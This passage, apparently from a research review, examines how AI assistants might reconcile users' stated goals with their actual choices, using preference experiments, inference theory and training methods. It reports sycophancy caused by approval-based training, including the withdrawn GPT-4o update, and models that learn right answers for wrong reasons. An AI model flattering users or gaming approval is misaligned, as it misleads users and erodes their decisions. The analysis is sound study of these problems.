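- Between the risky and safe bets, you take the risky one, because on numbers up to 40 the safe bet would leave you with €9 when you could have had €24.

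You now prefer safe to middle, middle to risky, and risky to safe. In an older experiment with the same bets at different stakes, 21 of 100 subjects made the same circular choices. To satisfy transitivity, you would have to change at least one of these choices, for example by taking the safe bet over the risky one.

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, subjects changed their choices to fit transitivity in 66% of 41 conflicts and dropped the rule in 5%. In another 12%, they changed something but were still inconsistent. But the bets in this experiment gave people less reason to choose in a circle. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, note that in two of the three transitivity tests one option was clearly the better bet, so anyone who broke the rule there had probably made a slip. People may be less willing to give up a choice they had a reason for than to correct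 a slip.

### Which rules people return to

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data. The original analysis combined all six rules, gave more weight to rules with more questions, and treated repeated answers from one person as independent. Bayle and colleagues corrected for this where they could and looked at each rule separately. People were reliably more likely to change their choices to fit a rule than to fit its opposite for only two of the rules: transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second rule, if you pick the train from a list of trains, coaches and flights, you should still pick it when the coach is sold out.

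They then tested the second of these rules, but not transitivity, in a new online experiment with 451 Americans. On average, people who asked for the rule and then broke it changed 21% of the offending choices to fit it, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The laboratory figures were 71% and 17%, so the pattern held but was much weaker. The online subjects also seem to have been less careful, since 78% asked for the rule and 51% for its opposite, which means at least 29% asked for both.

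A null result for the other four rules doesn't show that people reject them. One of these rules is to make the same choice when the same two bets come up again. Subjects changed their choices to fit it in 79% of conflicts, as often as for any other rule. But hardly any subjects had asked for the opposite rule, so there were only seven conflicts for comparison.

The evidence against independence is better. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this rule online with 500 people, who changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in another 31%. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may reject the rule, as Slovic and Tversky's results suggest, or may not see that they have broken it, because it involves bets whose prizes are chances at other bets. People who can't see the conflict may need a clearer explanation, while those who reject the rule need no help.

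Siding with the rule isn't a sign of careful thought either. In the same online experiment, people with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit the independence rule in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. People with above-average scores did each about equally often. An assistant shouldn't assume that a user who quickly says "You're right, book the train" has thought it over.

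### People who never wanted the rule

Herweg and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck. Their main experiment, at the University of Bonn, had 237 subjects and tested four rules, which they called "choice assistants". They left out the silly opposites of the standard rules, which might have made the standard rules look better than they were. Subjects reviewed all their relevant choices, not just those that broke a rule. At the start, only 40% to 83% of subjects asked for each rule, depending on the rule.

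Herweg and colleagues called breaking a rule a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and following it, and intentional if the person ended up not wanting the rule and still breaking it. Of the 240 cases that fit either description, 167 were intentional and 73 were mistakes.

Much of the disagreement comes from which people the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had asked for a rule and then broken it. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their data to people who had asked for the rule, the share of intentional cases fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 45% to 13% for the rule against taking a bet that is worse at every level of winnings.

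They had also expected people to break rules on purpose more often when the screen made potential regrets easy to see. But in another test, with 112 people and a plainer screen, 83% of transitivity violations were intentional, so the layout doesn't explain the difference between the studies.

"Intentional" may be too strong for some of these cases. In about 70% of these cases, the person had rejected the rule at the start and never changed their mind. They could be labeled intentional by changing nothing, which is also what a bored subject would do. Even so, it would be wrong to ignore these people when asking whether the rules bind everyone.

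When a user has announced a goal, the restricted figures are more relevant to an assistant, because that user is more like the subjects who asked for a rule. These figures suggest that the user may well want to revise their choice, but they are far too mixed to justify the assistant revising it without asking. If a user has never expressed interest in cutting emissions, the full figures are a reason not to present that goal as one they ought to have.

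### Showing the conflict without naming a rule

Researchers can also show people two of their own conflicting choices without showing them a rule. Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement. The students saw the same gamble described in different ways, for example as two coin flips in a row or as a single 25% chance. When a student's choices differed, the researchers showed the student both and asked whether it made sense for them to differ or whether they should be the same. The student could keep either choice, keep both or swap them.

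The researchers also showed pairs of choices that already matched, to see whether people would change an answer just because someone asked about it. The 237 students who returned for a second session a few weeks later revised an answer in 46% of inconsistent pairs, compared with 1.9% of matching pairs. Across both sessions, the rate of inconsistent choices fell from 22.4% to 8.4%, and the rate of circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. People came to follow every rule more often except the one about ignoring what might have happened instead, which fits Herweg and colleagues' interest in regret.

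Some of these revisions may not have been corrections, judging by the students' reasons. In 46% of cases, students said they had made a mistake the first time. In another 38%, they picked "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the rule, but the second sounds more like forming a preference than recovering one. When students kept an inconsistency, they mostly said that the two situations were different enough (57%) or that the options were equally good (25%).

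The students also became consistent without settling on the same answers each time. Their choices in the two sessions agreed 68% of the time before they reconsidered and 72% afterward. Most students faced different sums of money in the second session, but the improvement was similar among those who faced the same ones, from about 73% to 78%. If the procedure had uncovered firm preferences, the rise should have been larger. An assistant that talks a user through their conflicting choices may likewise get consistent answers that change when it repeats the exercise a month later.

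### Values that people call absolute

All these rules let people choose as they like as long as their choices are consistent. Some commitments rule out an option altogether. A user might say that they will never fly, or that no saving could justify buying clothes made by children. Baron and Leshner call such commitments protected values.

The subjects dropped some of these values after trying to imagine counterexamples, and they also tolerated violations that were small or unlikely. For example, someone may say that nothing could justify destroying a rainforest but still accept a slight risk to a small part of one.

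If people treated risks in proportion, that tolerance would give the value a price. Suppose a shopper who says that no saving could justify buying clothes made by children saves €10 on a shirt that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being such a garment. If $V$ is the cost they attach to buying one, then accepting the risk implies

$$\frac{V}{1000} \le 10, \quad\text{so}\quad V \le 10{,}000.$$

Most shoppers would be appalled to hear that their principle is worth at most €10,000 to them. They may have treated a 1 in 1,000 risk of buying child-made clothes as zero, or they may think that taking a small risk is different from knowingly doing wrong. So the purchase is a reason to doubt that they would keep to the principle however much it cost them, but it doesn't justify selling them clothes known to be child-made at a discount of more than €10,000.

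Imagining counterexamples also pushes people only toward loosening a commitment. A user who has sworn never to fly will probably make an exception if an assistant asks about visiting a dying parent. They might be just as ready to tighten the rule if it asked instead about all the trips they could have taken by train. Humphrey and Kruse's subjects moved both ways, depending on which argument they read. An assistant can reasonably ask once whether "never" includes emergencies, because it may have to act in one. It shouldn't keep looking for exceptions until the user gives up the rule.

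Admitting an exception also doesn't mean a person would give up their value for money. "Never, except to see a dying parent" still rules out nearly every flight, so treating the user as having a carbon price of a few hundred euros from then on would be a serious mistake.

### Ideal and actual preferences in recommendations

Evidence about everyday goals comes mostly from experiments that don't show people any conflict. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta and co-authors ran an experiment with about 6,500 people, comparing recommendations based on what each person actually preferred with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted to prefer. These ideals were the participants' own, so they aren't idealised preferences in the philosophers' sense.

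People clicked somewhat less on recommendations that fitted their ideals, but they felt better off, thought their time was better spent, and were willing to pay more for the service. This is good evidence that a company can serve people badly by looking only at their clicks, and it is more direct support for the abstract commitment than any of the experiments with bets provide.

The study doesn't show that people want a system to enforce their ideals. Participants could ignore a recommendation and lose almost nothing, whereas a user whose assistant has bought a train ticket has already spent €80. Saying that your time was well spent is also a stated preference, and people who have just read something worthy may give the answer that suits their ideals. The drop in clicks suggests that participants still had the preferences that conflicted with those ideals.

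The grocery shoppers who could swap items at the door were deciding about real food, and those who had swapped were less willing to give up the chance to swap than those who had not. If they had seen their swaps as lapses, one might have expected them to be more willing.

### From bets to train tickets

Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that others could use their method well beyond bets. For instance, they ask whether a health coach could make people better off by imposing consistency across menus. They didn't test this, and there are reasons to expect different results from those for bets.

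The most obvious difference is how much people give up by following the rule. A subject who revises a choice between two bets usually swaps one decent chance of winning a few dollars for another, while a user who changes a flight to a train gives up €80 and five hours. If the rule works partly as a tie-breaker, people should side with it less often when they have to give up more.

A conflict between a general goal and a single choice is also less clear than the one in the laboratory. Anyone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has violated transitivity, whatever else they care about. A user who wants to cut their emissions and books one flight may not have been inconsistent. To reproduce the laboratory conflict, they would need a rule specific enough to determine which ticket to buy, such as "take the train if it costs up to €100 more and takes up to six hours longer". Few people state their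 goals like that. A general goal also reflects the kind of person the user wants to be, so embarrassment could lead them to change their booking or to defend it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects had to keep a rule or drop it, whereas people can amend their everyday goals. An amended rule such as "Take the train unless someone is waiting for me" would have counted in the experiment as dropping the rule or leaving a conflict unresolved, but for many users it would be the most sensible answer.

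A better experiment would recruit people who are about to book real trips or order a month of groceries. Researchers would first offer them specific rules about emissions or health, and equally specific rules with no moral appeal, such as "take the earlier departure". The second kind would show how often people change a choice just to obey a rule they had accepted. Participants would then choose what to buy, with surcharges that vary at random, and the researchers would make the purchases.

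The researchers would show some people their conflicts, ask others to review choices that already fit their rules, and have a third group simply choose again. They would vary whether the rule or the purchase appeared first on the screen, and everyone could change the purchase, amend or drop the rule, or leave both alone. People who had declined the rules would stay in the experiment so that excluding them couldn't skew the result. The researchers would need about 380 people with a conflict in each group they compared to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a revision rate of 47% from one of 37%.

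The most informative answers would come a few weeks later, after people had taken the trip or eaten the food. The researchers would ask again, with new prices, and let people commit to following the rule for their next purchase. If those who had switched to the train mostly chose it again and committed to the rule, that would be strong evidence that their earlier flights had been mistakes by their own standards. If they mostly amended the rule to allow the flights, they would have learned from their concrete choices how much the goal mattered to them. If their answers depended on whether the rule or the ticket came first on the screen, those answers would be weak evidence of which side they took.

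## What an assistant can infer from statements and from choices

When an assistant can't ask its user about a conflict, it has to infer what the user would want from their past statements and choices. Past choices predict future choices slightly better than written instructions do, but the assistant can't tell from either whether a choice was a mistake.

### Thirteen choices or a page of instructions

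In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang had 267 adults in the United States choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and the agent's picks could determine their bonus, which gave them a reason to write useful instructions. Afterwards they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the AI.

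Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices correctly from the old choices, 71% from the instructions, and 65% with no information about the person. A standard economic model of risk-taking did about as well as Claude when both used the old choices.

Two old choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder pairs. Two choices from easy pairs, in which one lottery was clearly better, brought Claude only to 68%. Similarly, an assistant learns very little when a user turns down a train that costs €374 more than the flight, because nearly everyone would.

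The instructions did worse mainly because people struggled to describe their own preferences. When Claude wrote the instructions from each person's 13 choices, an agent following them scored 73%. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the ones people wrote, and contained the words "expected" and "value" far more often. So a written rule can capture almost everything useful in a set of choices. An assistant could draft one from a user's bookings, such as "take the train if it costs up to €50 more", and let the user correct it.

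People varied widely around these averages. Choices were the better source for 46% and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. The gap between the two sources was about one point among people who never showed Allais-type inconsistencies and about seven among those who showed them at every opportunity. People also couldn't tell which source served them better. When they had to hand their decisions to one of the two agents, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. A setting that lets users choose between "go by what I say" and "go by what I do" might therefore do little to improve accuracy.

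Claude's two predictions for the same person disagreed on a quarter of the questions. Since each question had only two answers, one prediction was right every time. If $q$ is the share of disagreements in which the choice-based prediction was right, the three-point gap implies

$$0.25\,(2q - 1) = 0.03, \quad\text{so}\quad q = 0.56.$$

That is a small advantage. Ellis and Huang also gave an agent both sources and recorded which one it followed when the two conflicted. The agent followed the written instructions 67% of the time with Claude and 49% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They suggest that training explains the difference, because Anthropic's method gives priority to goals that users state and OpenAI's doesn't do so in the same way. This is a conjecture, since the two models differ in many other ways and nobody varied the training while holding the rest fixed. Whatever the cause,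 assistants running on different models could buy different tickets even with the same instructions and booking history.

A smaller study also supports relying on choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of email scenarios and asked which email they would rather have an AI draft. A rule based on people's stated priorities predicted 57.7% of their 750 choices, one based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%, and one that weighted all the features equally predicted 58.9%. People ranked urgency as the most important feature, but it had no relation to their choices, which depended mostly on how much effort the email would take. The average ranks for urgency and effort were nearly the same (2.06 and 2.18 out of 4), so Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion.

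Both studies count a prediction as correct if it matches what the person chooses. That shows which source better predicts choices, but not which one an assistant should obey. Suppose a user writes "take the train if it costs up to €100 more", then flies every time and regrets it. An agent that predicted flights would score 100%, and one that followed the instruction would score zero. The scores would be the same if the user had never meant the instruction seriously. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when temptation or a wish to look good makes statements and choices differ, but their lotteries gave people little reason to feel either.

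### Two users with the same bookings

It might seem that an assistant could find out what a user really values by watching them for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this can't work without further assumptions. They split a person into values, $V$, and a decision process, $D$, which turns those values into behaviour and includes every bias and slip. If $\pi$ is what the person would do in every possible situation, an explanation fits when

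$$D(V) = \pi.$$

Any behaviour is compatible with any values, because a decision process could produce that behaviour whatever the values are. So even an assistant that knew what its user would book on every possible trip couldn't tell from those bookings alone what the user cared about.

The train shows how this can happen with ordinary values and an ordinary mistake. Suppose two users always book on the morning they travel. The train would save 0.2 tonnes of CO2 and cost each of them €130 in money and time. Only the carbon benefit comes later, so present bias shrinks it by a factor $\beta$, as in the snack example. With $p$ as the user's carbon price, they take the train only if

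$$\beta \times 0.2\,p > 130.$$

The first user has a carbon price of €350 a tonne and no present bias ($\beta = 1$). The saving is worth €70 to them, so they fly, and they have made no error. The second user has a carbon price of €700 and a $\beta$ of 0.5. The saving is worth €140 to them, which is more than the train costs, but at the moment of booking they treat it as €70 and also fly. Both users' bookings depend only on $\beta \times p$, which is 350 for each. They would make the same choice about every train they considered on the morning of travel, so an assistant couldn't distinguish them even after a thousand such bookings.

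Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, some useless explanations are very simple. One is that the user wants nothing and books flights by reflex, and another is that they value only doing exactly what they do. A realistic explanation has to include much more, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

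Every explanation also has a mirror image, in which the person has the opposite values and always does what serves them worst. In the mirror image for the first user, they would love to spend an extra €80 and five hours on a train, but always pick the ticket they like least. This explanation is almost as simple as the original because it differs only by two minus signs.

The argument about mirror images is stronger than the one about useless explanations, which relies on Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that realistic explanations are much more complex than the simplest ones. That conjecture might be false, because the shortest way to describe someone's behaviour might be to state their real values and their real mistakes. Physicists face a similar problem, since "whatever happens, happens" fits all their data too, and they still find simple laws. The argument about mirror images would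 hold even if the conjecture were false.

Of the two train users, simplicity may also favour the one with low concern and no error, because that explanation has no bias to describe. Language models may lean the same way. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked several models, the newest from 2024, to predict thousands of human choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. Its predictions for monkeys matched people's actual choices better than its predictions for people did. Human observers also assume that others choose rationally, and GPT-4o reached nearly the same conclusions as they did when inferring someone's preferences from their choices. Newer models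 may differ, but an assistant that assumes people choose rationally would conclude that the second user doesn't care much about carbon.

### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) explains how this causes trouble in systems people already use. It describes a hypothetical "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and manages it by buying only a few small bags. The pantry detects that the bags are emptying and orders bigger ones. It accurately predicts what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

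Kleinberg et al. call a task an inversion problem if its goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference, that the data don't measure directly. A submarine's sonar records only how long sound takes to return, but the crew can use physics to turn that time into a distance. Kleinberg et al. want to use psychology in the same way to infer mental states from clicks and purchases, and they think more data can't replace it. The comparison is limited because engineers can check a sonar reading against an object whose position they know, but nobody can look up a user's true carbon price.

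Their best evidence comes from an audit of Facebook that two of them helped to run. Facebook's feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race or religion above posts by other friends, even after the researchers controlled for the user's interest in the content. Yet when asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued both about equally. People choose new friends more deliberately, and the system that suggests them showed no such pattern. This suggests that the feed had learned from quick, automatic reactions that users wouldn't endorse.

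But Kleinberg et al. use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they have to assume that these idealized preferences are the ones to serve. Sugden, who wants to be free to buy a sweet drink on impulse, would reject that assumption, and more data about people's snacking would not settle the disagreement.

### What would tell a lapse from low concern

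Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative assumptions. These assumptions specify which values are likely and what counts as a mistake, and they can't come from observing behaviour alone. People constantly make them about each other and often agree. In a later essay, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) hopes that a system might need only a few labelled examples of biases before it could learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. He also describes a pessimistic case, in which preferences and biases are too entangled for the examples to help.

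Statements have the same problem as choices, because making a statement is also behaviour. A system could treat "I wish I'd taken the train" as something the user had a motive to say, like a dishonest politician's speech. An assistant has to make the modest assumption that its user usually means such remarks. It can then look for evidence beyond the user's bookings.

Choices made in calm conditions are probably the most useful. If the assistant asks the two users in January about a train in June, present bias no longer affects the comparison. The first user weighs €70 against €130 and picks the flight, while the second weighs €140 against €130 and picks the train. Their answers distinguish them, which even a thousand bookings couldn't do. But this works only if the January answers are free of other errors, and someone who hasn't taken a long train journey for years may not remember what five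 hours on board is like. The assistant would do better to ask on a quiet day a week or two after such a journey.

An assistant can also learn from a user's later regret if it asks about train journeys as well as flights. A user who regrets the flights but is glad they took the trains has probably been lapsing from their commitment. One who regrets both may simply dislike having to choose, and one who regrets a single flight may regret it only because of an overnight delay.

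Stated reasons are most informative when the user gives them while choosing. In Lai and colleagues' study, people mentioned urgency in about 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing, but 66% of people mentioned it when they looked back. A month after a trip, a user may say they flew because they were in a hurry, since that is the usual reason for flying. Reasons typed during the booking, such as "My mother's expecting me" or "I couldn't face five hours on a train", are better clues, though the second could describe either user.

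A request for help is strong evidence of a lapse, because a user who doesn't much care about carbon has no reason to ask the assistant to hide flights. The lack of a request is much weaker evidence that there is no lapse. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, models people who prefer to skip the donut shop until they are standing near it. A "sophisticated" person expects to give in and can plan a route that avoids the shop. A "naive" person doesn't expect to be tempted, so she takes a route past the shop and stops for a donut. She wouldn't think to ask for help, even though she wants to avoid donuts just as much as the sophisticated person does.

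None of this evidence is conclusive, so the assistant has to combine it. Suppose it initially considers a lapse and low concern equally likely, and that 60% of users who lapse later regret the flight, compared with 20% of users with low concern. If this user regrets the flight, a lapse becomes three times as likely as low concern, a probability of 75%. Nobody could estimate those percentages without first deciding which users had lapsed, so the calculation still depends on a normative assumption.

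Even a 75% chance of a lapse doesn't justify buying the train ticket on this trip. If the user lapsed, the train leaves them €10 better off by their own calm valuation. If they have low concern, it leaves them €60 worse off. On average they would lose €7.50, and the train becomes the better guess only when the chance of a lapse is above about 86%. If the train cost €80 in money and time together instead of €130, the user could gain €60 or lose €10, and a 75% chance of a lapse would be more than enough to justify the ticket.

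## How a model could be trained to handle the conflict

How an assistant weighs a user's goal against their booking depends largely on how its developer trained it. Developers mostly use two methods. In one, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they pick, which tends to favour whatever appeals to people when they can see the options. In the other, the developer writes principles and trains the model to follow them. Like "I want to cut my travel emissions", these principles are abstract commitments that rarely specify what should be given up for them.

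### What a reward model learns from comparisons

Suppose a user asks for a flight, and people paid to rate answers compare two replies. Reply A books the flight. Reply B first mentions the January goal and the train. A reward model gives each reply a score, $r$, and usually predicts the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

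Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices as closely as possible. If 80% of raters pick reply A, the gap between the scores settles near $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The gap is the same whether the raters pick A because they think users should get what they ask for or just because they find reply B annoying.

These raters usually aren't the user. They won't pay the €80 or sit on the train, so their concrete choice is between two replies rather than two tickets. The formula also doesn't force them to favour the flight. A developer could tell raters to prefer replies that take account of earlier goals, and the reward model would learn that preference instead.

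The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training multiplies the odds of giving reply A over reply B by

$$e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\lambda}.$$

If only 55% of raters prefer A, the gap is about 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.05$, a model that initially gave the two replies equally often would end up giving A about 98% of the time. Real training doesn't fully reach this theoretical result, but it can still turn a slight preference among raters into a reply the model gives almost every time.

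### Flattery and frankness

Sycophancy is the clearest example of such a preference. A sycophantic assistant agrees with users or praises them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed the kind of comparison data developers use for training and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

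In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested how flattery from AI models affects the people who receive it. They ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with a model. Flattering replies left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. People still rated those replies as better and were more willing to use the model again.

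OpenAI ran into the same problem with GPT-4o. In April 2025, it withdrew an update days after releasing it because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its written rules already discouraged sycophancy.

Many people say they want frankness, at least in general terms. Of Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's 1,500 respondents, 49% asked for truthfulness and 18% objected to AI that is biased or tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. Some wanted the truth even if "it hurts", but others wanted a model that would "validate why I may feel certain ways". The answers averaged 40 words, and nobody had to choose between a blunt reply and a pleasant one. The flattery experiments also involved different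 people. So it is likely, but not proven, that many people who ask for frankness would rate flattery higher.

Training on immediate approval teaches a model to side with whatever the user is saying at the moment, which may be the abstract commitment or the concrete choice. In January, a sycophantic assistant would praise a user's plan to fly less, and in June it would tell the same user that they deserve the flight they want to book.

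### From written principles to verdicts

A developer can train an assistant on written principles by giving a model a principle and two answers and having it pick the answer that fits the principle better. These choices replace or supplement human raters' judgments. The weakness is that a person or a model still has to decide how the general principle applies to each pair of answers.

OpenAI has used a model to rank answers according to the company's written rules, and it acknowledges that the ranking depends on which model is used. Its example is the rule that a model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which different readers could apply quite differently. It adds that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how its ranking model interpreted the rules. A developer can therefore write a rule against flattery but rely on a model trained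 on the preferences of people who like flattery to interpret it.

Anthropic's emphasis on stated goals may also be why Claude sided with users' written instructions more often than GPT-5.4 did.

### Anthropic's constitution

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, describe how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. (Carlsmith is the philosopher who concluded that our ideal selves are advisers we are free to ignore.) They ask Claude to attend to five things when it helps someone:

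- the person's immediate desires, which Claude should interpret "neither too literally nor too liberally"
- the final goals behind the request
- unspoken standards that the answer should meet
- the person's autonomy, including their right to make decisions about their own life
- their wellbeing, including how their life goes in the long term

It isn't obvious where cutting travel emissions belongs in this list. A final goal is the motive behind a request. Someone who asks Claude to fix a bug, for instance, probably wants the whole program to work. But the user wants the flight in order to have dinner with their mother, and the emissions goal competes with that request. Claude would have to treat the emissions goal either as an unspoken standard, which is odd because the user said it aloud, or as part of the user's wellbeing.

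The closest case that Askell and colleagues discuss is reliance on Claude, which they accept if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. The situation is different, they write, if the person has said they want to improve their own skills. Here a general goal changes how Claude should treat a later request. Askell and colleagues leave it to Claude's judgement whether to refuse to write the code or offer a lesson alongside it.

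They also warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell it to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants something done, it can voice its concerns but should still do it the user's way. In the train example, that suggests mentioning the January goal and then booking the flight. The hard case is when the user has gone to bed and left the booking to Claude, which then has to "appropriately balance" the five considerations without a ranking.

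### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec. An earlier version, *Model Spec* (2025), included misunderstood tasks among the risks and gave the example of an assistant that deletes files when a user says "clean up my desktop." OpenAI rewrote the document in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI's models need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions don't cover every situation. The new version has five core values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. It also explains how memories and past conversations should inform a model's view of what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

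The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone really wants. OpenAI asks the model to consider how the user might respond to new information or a chance to think. For example, the user might regret an angry email, or see that a choice that feels harder now "better serves their deeper commitments". The model can raise such points, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's response as "a decision the user has already made".

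Asking works well while the user is there to answer. When the user has left the booking to the assistant, it has to act on a prediction, whichever ticket it buys. OpenAI also wants the model to check when it expects that the user might not endorse a request on reflection. But that could be true of almost any request, so the instruction needs a threshold for how likely it must be.

OpenAI does favour explicit statements over apparent preferences on truthfulness and objectivity. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the rewrite, explains that a model can pick up a user's preferred tone from context but should depart from its defaults on these two only if the user says so. Under that rule, a model shouldn't treat a user's habit of rewarding flattery as a request for it.

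Models may not do this even when it is written down. OpenAI gives several reasons, one being that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. When OpenAI released the October version, it said that its current models didn't yet fully meet that version and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters.

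### Examples labelled by cause

A developer could train a model on many cases in which a user's goal and booking conflict, each labelled with the reason for the conflict and a good reply. For the six explanations of the flight, the examples might look like this:

| Why the user booked the flight | Evidence for the label | Reply to train |
|---|---|---|
| They hadn't known the cost when they set the goal | They lower the goal once they see the figures | Give the cost and the carbon saving, then book what they pick |
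| Another goal mattered more | They gave a reason while booking | Book the flight and ask whether to make a standing exception |
| They were tempted or inattentive | They chose the train when calm and regret the flight | Mention the goal once, and enforce it only if they have asked for that |
| They had wanted to look good | They pick the train only when colleagues will see | Book the flight without comment |
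| The screen shaped the choice | They switch when the order of the tickets changes | Show both tickets evenly and ask again |
| They changed their mind | They say so, and repeat it on another day | Delete the stored goal |

The most useful training examples would come in pairs that differ in one detail. For example, the user could book the same flight in both conversations but say "My mother's expecting me" in one and "I couldn't face five hours on a train" in the other. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Developers would also need plenty of ordinary bookings with no conflict, or the model may start to find broken promises where there are none.

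Good labels would be hard to get. When two people independently coded which values appeared in a sample of answers from Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's survey, their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They only had to decide what a short text mentioned, which is much easier than deciding why somebody bought a ticket. Asking users helps if the assistant does it during the booking, since people later misremember their reasons. Anyone who labels a booking as a lapse is making a value judgment, which the model will apply to millions of users who never agreed to it.

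### Feedback after the trip

A rater who judges a reply immediately has to guess how acting on it will turn out, and the reply can influence that guess. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a user that a train has tables and good wifi. The user gives the reply the highest rating and books the train. The developer would learn about the mistake only by asking the user again after the journey.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built this idea into a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*). Because waiting for real consequences is slow, a model simulates what would plausibly happen after the user follows the advice, and the evaluator sees this before giving a rating. In tests on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, the method served users' actual goals considerably better than training on immediate ratings, including when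 the evaluators were people. They also showed mathematically that hindsight helps even if the simulated outcomes come from the assistant's own model of the world.

The method deals well with false beliefs about the options, but it is less suited to the trade-off between the train and the flight. A traveller feels all five hours but not the 0.2 tonnes of carbon saved, so feedback after the journey will reflect the train's drawback better than its benefit. A simulation could show the saving, but its designer would decide how vivid to make it.

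The traveller also sees only one of the two outcomes, so someone who flew doesn't know whether they would have enjoyed the train. Later approval also depends partly on the choice itself. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had been unsure beforehand. A user who was torn between the tickets may therefore approve of whichever one the assistant bought, and in either case the assistant would learn that it had guessed right.

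### Limits on conflict between layers

*Constructive Alignment* takes a different approach, which is to measure how far a person's layers of preference disagree. The layers are short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to identity, and values. One could subtract a penalty from the assistant's reward whenever they conflict. Kanwal and Tran, who wrote the paper, set a cap instead. If $D_t$ is the disagreement between a user's layers at time $t$, the assistant may follow a policy only if

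$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_t \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\gamma$ can give less weight to distant conflicts and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of conflict that the designer tolerates.

One suggested measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, can range from 0 for full agreement to 1 for total disagreement. Suppose a user's short-term wants would lead them to take the train 20% of the time and their values 90% of the time. The divergence is then about 0.4. It falls to zero if the user comes to enjoy trains or stops caring about the climate, and the measure doesn't distinguish between these changes.

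The cap can also penalise an assistant for a conflict it didn't cause. Kanwal and Tran describe $\varepsilon$ as the disagreement that a system may induce, but the sum includes any disagreement the user already had. Over ten trips with no discounting, this user would reach a total of about 4 even if the assistant only listed tickets. To meet a cap of 3, the assistant would have to change the user somehow.

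Kanwal and Tran do limit such changes. They compare how the user's preferences develop with how they would have developed under some baseline, such as an assistant that intervenes very little, and cap the difference. They also require that the user endorse the final outcome. But if the cap is low and the user's conflict is large, there may be no policy that satisfies every limit at once.

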